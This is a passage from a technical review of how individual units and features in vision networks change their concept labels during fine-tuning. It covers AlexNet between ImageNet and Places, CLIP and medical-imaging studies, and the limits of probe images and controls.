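The ResNet-18 results fit the idea that interpretability and accuracy rise together, but the ResNet-50 results don't. Fewer of the ResNet-50's units were interpretable, even though together they covered the vocabulary better. One possible reason is that the anchor distance ignores duplicates, so the regulariser does not reward a network for keeping them. Even the ResNet-18's accuracy gain may not come from its concepts. Khan and colleagues trained on a reduced version of Places365, and many kinds of regularisation help when data are limited. Testing this would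 require a comparison with a regulariser unrelated to concepts.

More accurate networks also don't seem to have more interpretable units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares models with ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 85%. When people judged units from natural example images, interpretability didn't depend on accuracy, and with synthetic images it declined as accuracy rose.

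Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the kind of test behind these results, in which people see examples that strongly activate a unit and then choose which of two new images activates it more. When the examples were replaced with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Measured against these baselines, the transformer became the more interpretable model, so small differences between models in such tests are unreliable.

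Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using different tasks. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not single units. Interpretability had no significant correlation with ImageNet accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out. A rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, and the measured values ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. These values make a strong positive relationship unlikely, but a moderate negative one remains possible. Interpretability was much better predicted by how tightly a feature's response was concentrated in one part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking scores.

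## Fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues tested whether units change when the task changes. They trained one AlexNet on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and fine-tuned it on the 365 scene classes of Places365, and did the reverse with a second AlexNet. They dissected conv5 at successive checkpoints, as they had for training from scratch.

A little over half of the units in each network had the same top label before and after fine-tuning. The rest changed, usually to a concept that looked somewhat similar.

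### Detector counts, speed and accuracy

In their workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues count 49 object detectors in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, before fine-tuning. These covered 21 objects, most often dogs. The same architecture trained on Places had 81 detectors for 40 objects, most often water. If fine-tuning makes a network resemble one trained on the new dataset from the start, the number of distinct objects detected should roughly double when the ImageNet network is fine-tuned on Places, and roughly halve when the Places network is fine-tuned on ImageNet.

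The number of unique object detectors changed in the expected direction in both cases. When a network trained on Places365 was fine-tuned on ImageNet, the number slowly fell. When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places365, the number dropped at first and then kept rising.

The number of distinct objects detected falls with fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet, mostly because fewer units match any object in the vocabulary. Duplicate dog detectors explain little of the drop, since the ImageNet network has far fewer object detectors in total and only slightly more per object (2.3 compared with 2.0).

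Zhou and colleagues don't explain the early drop during fine-tuning to Places. One plausible reason is that units lose their old concepts before they match new ones well enough to pass the cut-off. Another is that the new output layer normally starts with random weights. Until it learns something useful, the error signals that reach conv5 through it are partly noise and could damage working detectors. This should happen in both directions, though, and Zhou and colleagues describe no separate early dip during fine-tuning to ImageNet.

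Fine-tuning on Places converged faster than training from scratch and reached almost the same accuracy. The speed comparison is rough because the from-scratch curve comes from the baseline network, which learned the 205 classes of Places205.

Pre-training helps accuracy much more when the new dataset is small. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained the same architecture on half of SUN, a dataset of about 108,000 images in 397 scene classes. The network reached 35.7% accuracy from scratch and 52.2% when it started from ImageNet weights. Places365 has about 30 times as many training images, so a network can learn good scene features from it without pre-training.

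### How many units changed, and to what

Fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places left the top label unchanged for 139 of the 256 units (54.3%), and fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet left it unchanged for 135 (52.7%). The difference of four units is too small to suggest that either direction is more disruptive.

Zhou and colleagues then sorted the 117 units that changed on the way to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

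| What the two concepts share | Units | Share of the 117 | Share of all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Similar texture | 31 | 26.5% | 12.1% |
| Similar colour | 18 | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Similar type of object | 13 | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| Nothing clear | 8 | 6.8% | 3.1% |

They conclude that the concepts before and after often share low-level properties such as colour and texture. The colour and texture groups make up 49 of the 117 units, or 42%. Including shape raises the figure to 82%, but shape isn't always a low-level property. The outline of a four-legged animal, for example, is more complex than a round outline. The table also puts each unit in only one group, although a unit that went from dogs to horses could reasonably count under shape, texture or type of object.

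There is no chance level against which to judge the small number of units with no clear similarity. Two concepts can resemble each other in four ways, so if unrelated concepts had an even chance of seeming alike in each, one pair in 16 (6%) would have nothing in common, about the same as the 7% in the table. The true chances of seeming alike are probably lower, especially for type of object. Someone could measure them by shuffling the "after" concepts among the 117 units and asking raters, who don't know which pairs are real, to sort the pairs again. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, and they give no breakdown for the 121 units that changed in the other direction.

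### Individual units on the way to Places

In the best-known example, unit 15 first detected white dogs, then the colour "white", then the texture "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units change category in this way when a network is trained from scratch, so fine-tuning may allow changes that ordinary training rarely produces.

White fur and falling water are both bright, pale and finely streaked, so the unit may have responded to that appearance throughout, while training changed which white things activated it most. Midway through, when neither dogs nor waterfalls dominated, a colour or texture would have been the best available label. The labels fit this explanation, but confirming it would require the unit's responses to individual images at each stage.

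The workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues includes a similar case, a unit that changed from detecting "green" to detecting "baseball field". Here too the unit seems to have kept responding to the same colour, since much of a baseball field is grass.

Units 136 and 144 began as dog detectors and became detectors for horses and cows. Places has no animal classes, but animals can help identify a scene. Zhou and colleagues point out that many Places categories, such as pasture and corral, contain horses and cows. A dog is a poorer clue because it can turn up in a living room, in a park or on a beach. This agrees with the same group's earlier finding that objects get more units when they are the best clue to more scene classes. The change was probably also easy, since a dog detector already responds to fur, legs and a head.

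### Why dog detectors multiply on ImageNet

In the other direction, several units turned into dog detectors. Unit 132 went from "hair" to "dog" early in fine-tuning. The workshop paper describes units that began with different concepts and came to detect dog-related ones, such as ears and dogs' heads.

Training on ImageNet favors having several dog detectors because more than a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Telling a Shetland sheepdog from a collie takes several units that respond to different heads, ears and coats, whereas one good dog detector would be enough to tell dogs from trucks. These distinctions between breeds are of little use for classifying scenes.

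Unit 132 may have switched early because human hair closely resembles fur. Unit 15, whose old and new concepts are less similar, took longer and passed through two other labels first. Zhou and colleagues show full histories for only two units in each direction, which is too few to tell whether units with similar old and new concepts generally switch sooner.

On the project page, Bau and colleagues describe unit 15, whose label changed from dog to waterfall, as an example of units changing roles. Labels alone cannot establish that a unit's role has changed, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection against dissection in general. Ablating unit 15 before and after fine-tuning would show whether its role had moved from dog classes to waterfall scenes.

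### Does fine-tuning reuse low-level features?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to feature reuse. A natural interpretation is that the early layers keep their filters for edges, colours and textures, while conv5 recombines them into new detectors. They tracked only conv5 during fine-tuning, so evidence about the early layers must come from other experiments.

In the classic transfer experiment, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, 2014) split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general.

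Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying more layers lowered accuracy, but Yosinski and colleagues showed that the change of classes didn't cause all of this loss. Their control was a "selffer" network, whose copied layers came from the B network itself. Freezing layers 3, 4 or 5 and relearning the layers above them lowered accuracy even in this network, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that adaptation by themselves. For layers 3 to 5, this lowered accuracy more than the features' specificity to A did. Specificity had the larger effect only at layers 6 and 7.

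Conv5 features can be fairly general, at least between two random halves of ImageNet that both contain dogs and cats. Features transferred less well when Yosinski and colleagues put the man-made objects in one half and the natural ones in the other. They didn't test the move from objects to scenes, which is also a large change.

Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on SUN, a scene dataset. Accuracy was 52.2% when they fine-tuned the whole network and 51.6% when they fine-tuned only the fully connected layers, which follow conv5. The ImageNet-trained conv5 was therefore almost as useful for scenes without fine-tuning as with it. In a separate test, fine-tuning on a small object-detection dataset noticeably changed class selectivity only in layers 6 and 7.

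This is strong evidence that the existing features are reusable. But if conv5 hardly needs to change for scene classification, it is harder to explain why nearly half of its units got a new label after fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places. The amount of data is probably part of the reason. In Agrawal and colleagues' detection experiments, fine-tuning every layer instead of only the fully connected ones improved the score by 0.8 points with about 13,000 labelled objects and by 3.2 points with about 37,000. Places365 provides far more data for improving conv5. Some of the new labels may also reflect changes that made little difference to accuracy.

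The speed of fine-tuning is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the images of a new task into square blocks and shuffled them. Images shuffled in smaller blocks contain fewer recognisable patterns, and those shuffled pixel by pixel contain no recognisable edges, textures or objects. They then trained some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

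On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of the pre-trained networks shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if it came from reused features. Training from ImageNet weights, however, stayed about as fast, while training from random weights slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the gain in speed is independent of feature reuse and comes partly from low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. Zhou and colleagues' network could therefore have converged faster even if none of its dog or texture detectors had been useful for scenes.

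A better argument for reuse is that the weights move little during fine-tuning. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on ordinary photographs, the distance between its weights before and after was about 165. The distance between the pre-trained network and one trained from scratch on the new task was about 797. This larger figure is partly inflated, because two separately trained networks would be far apart even if they had learned the same features in different units. Still, a unit whose weights move only a little is likely to keep some of its old response.

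### Pictures of units during transfer

In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of inheritance in every convolutional layer of InceptionV1, a deeper network than AlexNet. They took the network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CelebA, over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Before and after fine-tuning, they generated an image that strongly activates each unit.

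In the lowest layers, most units kept their pattern and changed only the colours they responded to most strongly. In the middle layers, small adjustments turned some detectors for parts of animal faces into detectors for parts of human faces, much as the dog detector became a horse detector.

Units also tended to keep their spatial scale during transfer. The generated images contain repeating patterns, and the distance between repeats, which ranges from 4 to about 120 pixels depending on the unit, usually stayed about the same. Researchers can measure this distance, so the finding doesn't depend on someone's judgement that two concepts look alike. Zhou and colleagues' similarity types have no equivalent measurement.

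The highest layers fit less well with the idea that the network reuses existing features. Their images before and after transfer rarely looked alike, and facial features appeared after the network had seen only 100 to 600 new photographs. Szabó and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the network learned those features during the transfer. All of this evidence comes from visual inspection, and they warn that people easily see stories in ambiguous pictures.

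Together, these experiments support reuse most clearly in the early layers. In conv5, reuse seems to be partial. Many units keep some of their old response, but the proportion is uncertain. The reuse of low-level features also doesn't explain why a particular unit comes to detect a particular concept.

### Units that keep their label

Some of the 139 units with unchanged labels probably kept them because their concepts were useful for both datasets, since ImageNet and Places both contain grass, sky and buildings. Others may have kept their labels only because changing those units would not have improved performance on the new task.

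Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, show this in a simplified mathematical model of a network that learns one task after another. Each feature $i$ has a vector $\phi_i$, which determines how the layer encodes it, and the new task reads the layer through a set of weights $w$. The average change in the vector at each step of training is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i] = -\eta\Bigl(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Bigr)\,w$$

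Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the new task's output relies on feature $j$. $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average product of the activations of features $i$ and $j$, so it is large when the two are often active together. $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new task's labels.

If a feature is never active on the new images, both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero, and its vector doesn't change. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can still make an unused feature fade. The features most at risk of changing are those active in both tasks but predicting opposite things.

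Similarly, in AlexNet, a unit with no output anywhere in an image receives no error signal from that image. If Places contains few dogs' faces, a unit that responds only to them may stay a dog detector because it is almost always inactive. A unit that also responds to other white, streaky things will be active in many scenes, so training can change it. This might explain why unit 15 changed, though nobody has checked how active it was on Places images at the start of fine-tuning.

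The model leaves out much of what happens in a real network. It has a single layer and adjusts the feature vectors directly, whereas in AlexNet the layers below conv5 also change and can alter a unit's response even if the unit's own weights stay fixed. The model still gives reason not to treat an unchanged label in the counts as proof of reuse. Measuring the activity of the 139 units on Places images, and ablating them after fine-tuning, would show which ones are useful and which are idle.

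### Missing controls

The experiment's most serious gap is that Zhou and colleagues report no control in which a network is trained further on the same data. Some labels would change even if the dataset didn't, partly because some units match two concepts almost equally well. These near-ties would also exaggerate the similarity between old and new concepts, because a unit that switches labels without really changing will often switch between two things that look alike.

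The published unit lists for the baseline Places205 network give a rough estimate of how many units change label when the dataset stays the same. Between iterations 1,200,818 and 2,400,818, 36 of the network's 256 units got a different top label.

| Training | Units with a new top label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Places205, continued on Places205 | 36 | 14% |
| ImageNet, then Places365 | 117 | 46% |
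| Places365, then ImageNet | 121 | 47% |

Fine-tuning changed more than three times as many labels, so the new dataset very likely had an effect. But the estimate suggests that about 36 of the 117 changes (31%) might have happened anyway. The true number could be higher because the comparison comes from late in a very long run, when updates are usually small, whereas fine-tuning often starts with larger ones.

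A selffer network like those of Yosinski and colleagues would provide a proper control. Researchers would give the ImageNet AlexNet a new random output layer and train it on ImageNet again, with the same learning rate and number of iterations as the network fine-tuned on Places. They could then subtract its label changes from the 117. If the count of unique detectors also dropped early in this network, the new output layer would be the likely cause of the drop during fine-tuning on Places. Yosinski and colleagues trained similar networks, with every layer free to learn, and found that accuracy stayed close to its original level, but they didn't label the units.

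Other evidence suggests that more training on one dataset can shift labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares two ImageNet-trained versions of ResNet-50. The more extensively trained version had more units for high-level concepts such as animals and fewer for parts of animals. These are separate networks, so the comparison doesn't show any one unit changing, but it means that a shift toward animal detectors doesn't require a change of dataset.

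The counts also include every unit, however weak its label. If the fine-tuned networks had about as many detectors as the baseline Places205 network, well over half of the units counted were below the cut-off for a detector, where labels are less stable. Counting only units that were detectors both before and after fine-tuning would give a smaller but more meaningful number.

Uncertainty from the choice of probe images is probably a smaller problem. Yan and colleagues relabelled a ResNet-50 with 100 random resamplings of the probe images and found Network Dissection's labels more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. Using the same images before and after fine-tuning reduces this uncertainty further.

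The experiment covers only one layer of one architecture, so a concept that disappears from conv5 may still exist elsewhere in the network. Järve and colleagues tracked features across all layers of a vision transformer during training from scratch and found that some moved between layers, more often to earlier layers than to deeper ones. Most of this movement happened early in training. It is unknown whether it starts again when the dataset changes. If it does, a concept that moved to conv4 would appear lost in a study of conv5 alone.

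### Evidence from modern networks

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a modern network, labeling units before and after fine-tuning in both directions. Two studies of CLIP's image encoder cover parts of the question.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP encoders on ImageNet and counted how many of Broden's concepts each one represented. They counted a concept if at least one direction across many units reliably separated images with the concept from images without it (an average precision of at least 0.9). The encoders represented fewer concepts after fine-tuning. In the models they compared in detail, the original encoder represented between 77 and 105 concepts that were missing from both the fine-tuned version and a network trained only on ImageNet.

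This roughly matches the slow fall in unique detectors from Places to ImageNet. In both cases, a network was fine-tuned on ImageNet after learning a wider range of concepts from another dataset. The match isn't exact because CLIP learned from captions, and Crabbé and colleagues think language is the main reason for its wide range. They also found that fine-tuning didn't always add many of the concepts found only in ImageNet-trained networks, so the change in these encoders was more a loss of concepts than an exchange.

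Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, studied a lighter form of adaptation that adds a few learned inputs to CLIP and leaves its weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features most active for each class before and after adaptation. For scene classes from SUN, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 68.7% to 77.9%. On average, about 11 features per class were highly active both before and after, and only 0.02 went from low to high activity. Results on ImageNet were similar, with a smaller gain in accuracy.

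Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new classes. Because the weights were frozen, large changes in the features were unlikely from the start, and an autoencoder trained on the original CLIP could have missed a concept that was new to the adapted model. But the result agrees with work on SUN ten years earlier, in which Agrawal and colleagues found that retraining only the layers after conv5 gave nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. A network can get much better at recognising scenes while its existing detectors stay largely the same, so the label changes in AlexNet's conv5 may not have been necessary for most of its accuracy on Places.

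## Fine-tuning on narrower and more distant tasks

Fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places replaces one broad collection of everyday photographs with another. Many practical tasks are narrower, such as telling 200 bird species apart, or use very different images, such as blood cells under a microscope. Networks fine-tuned on such tasks seem to detect a smaller range of concepts and have more units for colours or textures. It is hard to tell how much of this change is real, because researchers have often labelled the units using photographs that show nothing from the new task.

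### Birds and blood cells

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, studied three vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. One was trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP on images with captions. The researchers fine-tuned each model once on photographs of 200 bird species and once on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They then used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 units in each of the 12 layers, with ImageNet and Broden as probe images and 20,000 common English words as the vocabulary.

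Averaged over the three models, the late layers had fewer distinct concepts after fine-tuning. They had started with about twice as many as the early layers, so they could lose the most. To see which kinds of concept had changed, Dorszewski and colleagues sorted the labels into categories with the help of two chatbots and adjusted the result by hand.

| Share of labelled units | After fine-tuning on birds | After fine-tuning on blood cells |
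|---|---|---|
| Colours | higher | higher |
| Textures and materials | about the same | higher |
| Natural elements and organisms | slightly higher | lower |
| Objects and machines | lower | lower |
| Activities | lower | lower |

The shifts were larger for blood cells, which look least like the original training images. Because the table shows shares, a category's figure can fall without the category losing any units. For example, if many previously unlabelled units became colour detectors, the share for objects could fall even if every object unit kept its label.

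The number of distinct concepts depends on which labels a study accepts. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units whose labels scored above the average for their layer. In the three models before fine-tuning, this left an average of 309 to 323 labelled units per layer, about 40% of each layer's 768 units.

With this rule, the number of labelled units stays roughly constant even if all the labels become worse matches, because the average falls with them. A drop in distinct concepts therefore means that more units share a label. For example, if a layer keeps 320 labelled units while fine-tuning reduces its concepts from 160 to 128, the number of units per concept rises from 2 to 2.5. Many units in early layers already share a label. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, 19 units had the label "green".

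The rule makes layers easier to compare, but it can't show whether fine-tuning made units less interpretable overall. If half of a layer's units stopped matching any word, about 40% could still score above the new average. Dorszewski and colleagues report that their fine-tuning results also hold with a fixed threshold, so the rule probably didn't cause them.

The three models differed most on birds. CLIP's late layers gained many units for natural elements and organisms, while the supervised transformer changed little and DINOv2 hardly at all. DINOv2 still classified the birds best, with 87% accuracy, versus 84% for the supervised transformer and 80% for CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 already had most of the concepts it needed.

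The learning rate doesn't explain this difference. CLIP and DINOv2 were fine-tuned at the same rate, and the supervised transformer changed little at a rate ten times higher. DINOv2 changed considerably on blood cells, moving toward colours and textures, so its concepts aren't generally resistant to fine-tuning. Three models are too few to show that networks whose concepts change less usually perform better.

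Stable category shares can also hide changes in individual units. If 50 units switched from "dog" to "bird", the share for natural elements and organisms would stay the same. The vocabulary of common words probably misses the details that separate similar species, such as the shape of a beak or a stripe above the eye. Dorszewski and colleagues have published the fine-tuned models, so other researchers could count how many units changed label, as Zhou and colleagues did for ImageNet and Places.

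### Retinal images

Khan and colleagues used Concept-Monitor to track a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet as they fine-tuned it to classify diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The network reached 72.8% accuracy. They labelled its units with CLIP-Dissect, using Broden for both the probe images and the vocabulary.

At the start, the units in the network's last stage detected varied, high-level concepts. By epoch 29, fewer units had object or scene labels, while the number with texture and material labels had held steady or grown. Most of the interpretable units were now texture units, and the most interpretable ones responded to dots and patterns. Khan and colleagues had expected this because the disease appears in retinal photographs as dots and changes in texture.

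They also measured the average distance between pairs of units on the concept map. It fell from 0.735 to 0.726, which they take as confirmation that the units became less separated. This is weak evidence, because the drop is only 1.2% and comes from a single run. In their scene networks, the anchor distance, a related measure on the same kind of map, varied by 0.003 to 0.007 between runs, which is not much less than the retinal network's change of 0.009.

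An average over all pairs could also hide a large change in a small group of units. The last stage of a ResNet-34 has 512 units. If 57 of them moved to the same point and all other distances stayed the same, the average would fall by about 1.2%. The figure could therefore reflect a large change in a ninth of the units, a slight change in all of them, or noise. The shift in label categories is better evidence that the units changed, though it comes from the same run.

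### Everyday photographs as probe images

Neither study labelled the units with images from the new medical task. A unit in the retinal network might have learned to detect microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that appear as red dots early in the disease. Broden has no retinal photographs, so the unit would respond most strongly to whatever looks most similar, such as spotted fabric. CLIP-Dissect would then label it "dotted", even if it detected microaneurysms very well. Similarly, a unit that detects the stained nucleus of a blood cell might be labelled "purple".

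The increase in colour and texture labels may therefore mean that the networks came to rely on simple patterns, or that they learned specific medical concepts that resemble simple patterns in everyday photographs. The loss of object labels is easier to interpret. Everyday photographs can be used to test whether a unit still responds to cars or dogs, so they can show that an old concept has weakened even when they can't show what replaced it.

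In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the choice of probe images can change which network appears to have more concepts. They compared a convolutional network trained on ImageNet with a version trained further on mammograms and radiology reports. Their vocabulary had 369 mammography terms, chosen with the help of radiologists, and 394 general terms. The mammography network had more concepts of both kinds when the probe images were mammograms, but the ImageNet network had more of both when they were ImageNet photographs.

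The ImageNet network even appeared to have more mammography concepts, although the probe images showed dogs and other everyday subjects. Those labels are very unlikely to be correct. The vocabulary has so many medical terms that some will match a unit's responses by chance.

The reversal can't be attributed to the images alone, because Salahuddin and colleagues also changed the model that matches images to words. They used general CLIP for both networks on the ImageNet photographs, but a different matching model for each network on the mammograms. The ImageNet network's matching model combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on biomedical text, apparently without training the two to match each other. Its poor matches may explain why the ImageNet network seemed to have so few concepts.

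Their test of fine-tuning is better controlled, because the mammograms and the matching model stayed the same. They fine-tuned the mammography network separately on several tasks and compared each result with the original. The network fine-tuned to find suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits) gained calcification concepts. In its last layer, seven terms appeared only after fine-tuning, including "eggshell calcification", and three appeared only before, including "amorphous calcification". Most of the gained terms describe benign deposits, whereas amorphous calcifications can indicate cancer. The network fine-tuned to classify breast density had slightly fewer density concepts than before, so fine-tuning on a narrow task doesn't always add concepts related to that task.

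The threshold favoured the fine-tuned networks in this comparison. Salahuddin and colleagues accepted a concept only if its score reached the higher of the two networks' average scores for that layer, and the fine-tuned networks had the higher averages. Some of the original network's concepts may have missed this threshold, which would exaggerate the gain in calcification concepts. The fine-tuned networks lost density concepts despite this advantage, so the loss is slightly more convincing than the gain.

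Using mammograms as probe images doesn't solve the whole problem either. One unit's five best terms all contained "calcification", and its top images did show calcifications. But one of the terms was "stable calcification", which no one can identify from a single image because "stable" means the deposit hasn't changed over time. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes matches the keyword but misses the finer distinction. The seven new terms may therefore reflect a stronger response to calcifications in general rather than seven new detectors.

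Other researchers also match their tools to the images the network processes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) extends unit labelling to skin lesions, using a version of CLIP specialised for them. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examines a model of infant learning using pictures of objects that suit it better than ImageNet, but still finds units whose labels don't fit their top images.

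A unit's label can also be tested on new images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate images of a proposed concept and measure how often they activate the unit. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" but 26% for "small round beards", although both descriptions came from images that strongly activated it. In a ResNet-50, labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 55% to 58%, while labels from their own method, which removes proposals that fail the test, averaged about 86%.

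For the retinal network, a researcher could compare a unit's responses to generated microaneurysms and generated polka dots, but this would work only if the generated microaneurysms were accurate. A more reliable test would use real retinal photographs in which doctors had outlined the lesions. Network Dissection could then measure how much the unit's activations overlap with the outlined lesions before and after fine-tuning.

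### New concepts and new links in CLIP

CLIP can get better at a task by detecting something new in the images or by linking concepts it already detects to the right classes. When Lim and colleagues adapted CLIP without changing its weights, the changes they found for scenes and ImageNet were almost all new links of this kind. They ran the same analysis on nine other datasets, some much further from everyday photographs.

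Their sparse autoencoder divided the activity of a late layer into 49,152 features. They measured each feature's activity for a class by counting the image patches that activated it. If a feature went from low to high activity, that would be evidence that the network now detected something in images of that class that it had detected weakly or not at all before. If the same features stayed highly active while accuracy rose, the improvement would have to come mainly from how the network used them.

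The table shows averages per class for five of the datasets, for the classes used in adaptation.

| Dataset | Features high before and after | High to low | Low to high | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7% → 31.2% |
| General objects (Caltech101) | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.6% → 97.5% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
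| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

Flowers are the clearest case of new links between features and classes, because accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the highly active features hardly changed. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with a vector for each class name. The adaptation method adds learned inputs to the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so it can change which visual features count toward a class without changing the features themselves.

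Lim and colleagues also tested this by removing all but the most active features for each class and running the classification again. With the same number of features, the adapted model was consistently more accurate than the original. This is better evidence than the counts alone because it shows that the adapted model makes better use of similar information.

The new links don't necessarily improve accuracy on other classes from the same dataset. Accuracy fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%, on the half of the flower classes left out of adaptation. It fell from 62.4% to 55.8% on the satellite classes left out.

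New links explain less of the improvement on satellite images. Of the features highly active after adaptation, about 37% had gone from low to high activity, compared with 16% for textures and 0.1% for flowers. Features for aerial views in general were active throughout, while some of the newly active ones were specific to a class of land. The autoencoder had learned all of these features from the original model's responses to ImageNet, so CLIP was already using even the newly active ones for other images before adaptation.

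This fits the results for birds and blood cells, where the more distant task also produced the larger change. But the satellite result is less affected by the problem of probing with everyday images, because Lim and colleagues measured activity on the satellite images themselves and used ImageNet mainly to interpret each feature.

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compares a robot-control model before and after fine-tuning on a particular robot dataset. It describes MLP units by the outputs they promote, so it needs no probe images. Almost all of the largest changes involved the tokens that encode the robot's movements. Common words from the task instructions became only 1.2 times more frequent among the promoted outputs. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changed which actions the units promoted, although this method can't detect changes in what the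 units respond to.

### When all of CLIP's weights can change

CLIP's features change much more when fine-tuning can alter the weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), Morelli, Uselis and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image encoder on ImageNet. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the original encoder's output and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured feature overlap, the proportion of active features that were active both before and after fine-tuning.

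| Version of CLIP | Feature overlap | Unexplained variance | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered or harder versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.19 | 1.28 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.43 | 0.65 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty for any change in the output vectors | 0.67 | 0.23 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
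| Penalty for newly active features | 0.78 | 0.25 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the autoencoder no longer describes the network properly, so the 19% overlap does not establish a massive loss of concepts. The autoencoder's unexplained variance is 1.28, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the result of always guessing the average output. If fine-tuning had only rotated the space of output vectors, the old features would also fail to match, even though all the information was still there.

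Rotation can't fully explain the change in output. Morelli and colleagues also compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotation and uniform scaling, and the similarity to the original was only 0.40. A more general linear transformation could still account for part of the remaining change.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested this possibility in a ResNet-18 that learned one task after another. They used a linear map from the later network's activity to the earlier network's and recovered many features that had seemed to disappear. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't establish that a concept is gone.

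Fine-tuning with either penalty kept most of the features, and the autoencoder still worked, yet ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy figures for ordinary fine-tuning and weight averaging come from earlier studies, so small differences may not mean much. But a network clearly doesn't need to replace four-fifths of its active features to learn ImageNet's classes well.

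The feature-based penalty lets existing features strengthen or weaken but discourages new ones. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the features for both were still active, but the pirate-ship feature was now stronger. This resembles the new links that Lim and colleagues found, except that here the strengths of the features themselves changed.

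The autoencoder may not have been essential to this result, since the simpler penalty, which discourages any change in the output vectors, gave almost the same accuracy. The feature-based penalty also depended heavily on the autoencoder's settings. When Morelli and colleagues doubled the number of features active per image without readjusting the penalty, accuracy on one altered version of ImageNet dropped from 78.5% to 72.0%.

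Their results also complicate advice from Masip and colleagues, who argue that preventing forgetting requires preserving how features connect across layers, not just constraining the final representation. In CLIP, constraining only the final representation was enough to retain performance on several other datasets. Average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 86.7% for the original model and 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But those datasets, like ImageNet, mostly contain everyday objects. On a task as distant as blood cells, the same constraint might prevent the network from learning concepts it needs.

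## Whether to follow units or features

When a unit stops detecting dogs, the network may have lost the concept, or it may now detect dogs with other units. The unit's label doesn't show which happened. This matters because nearly half of AlexNet's conv5 units got a new label when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the network. The alternative is to follow features, whichever units carry them.

### How a rotation changes labels but keeps the information

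Imagine a layer with two units, A and B, and four kinds of image. The table gives each unit's activation minus its average, so values can be negative. At the earlier checkpoint, A responds most to dogs and B to cars. Further training then rotates the layer's activity by about 53 degrees:

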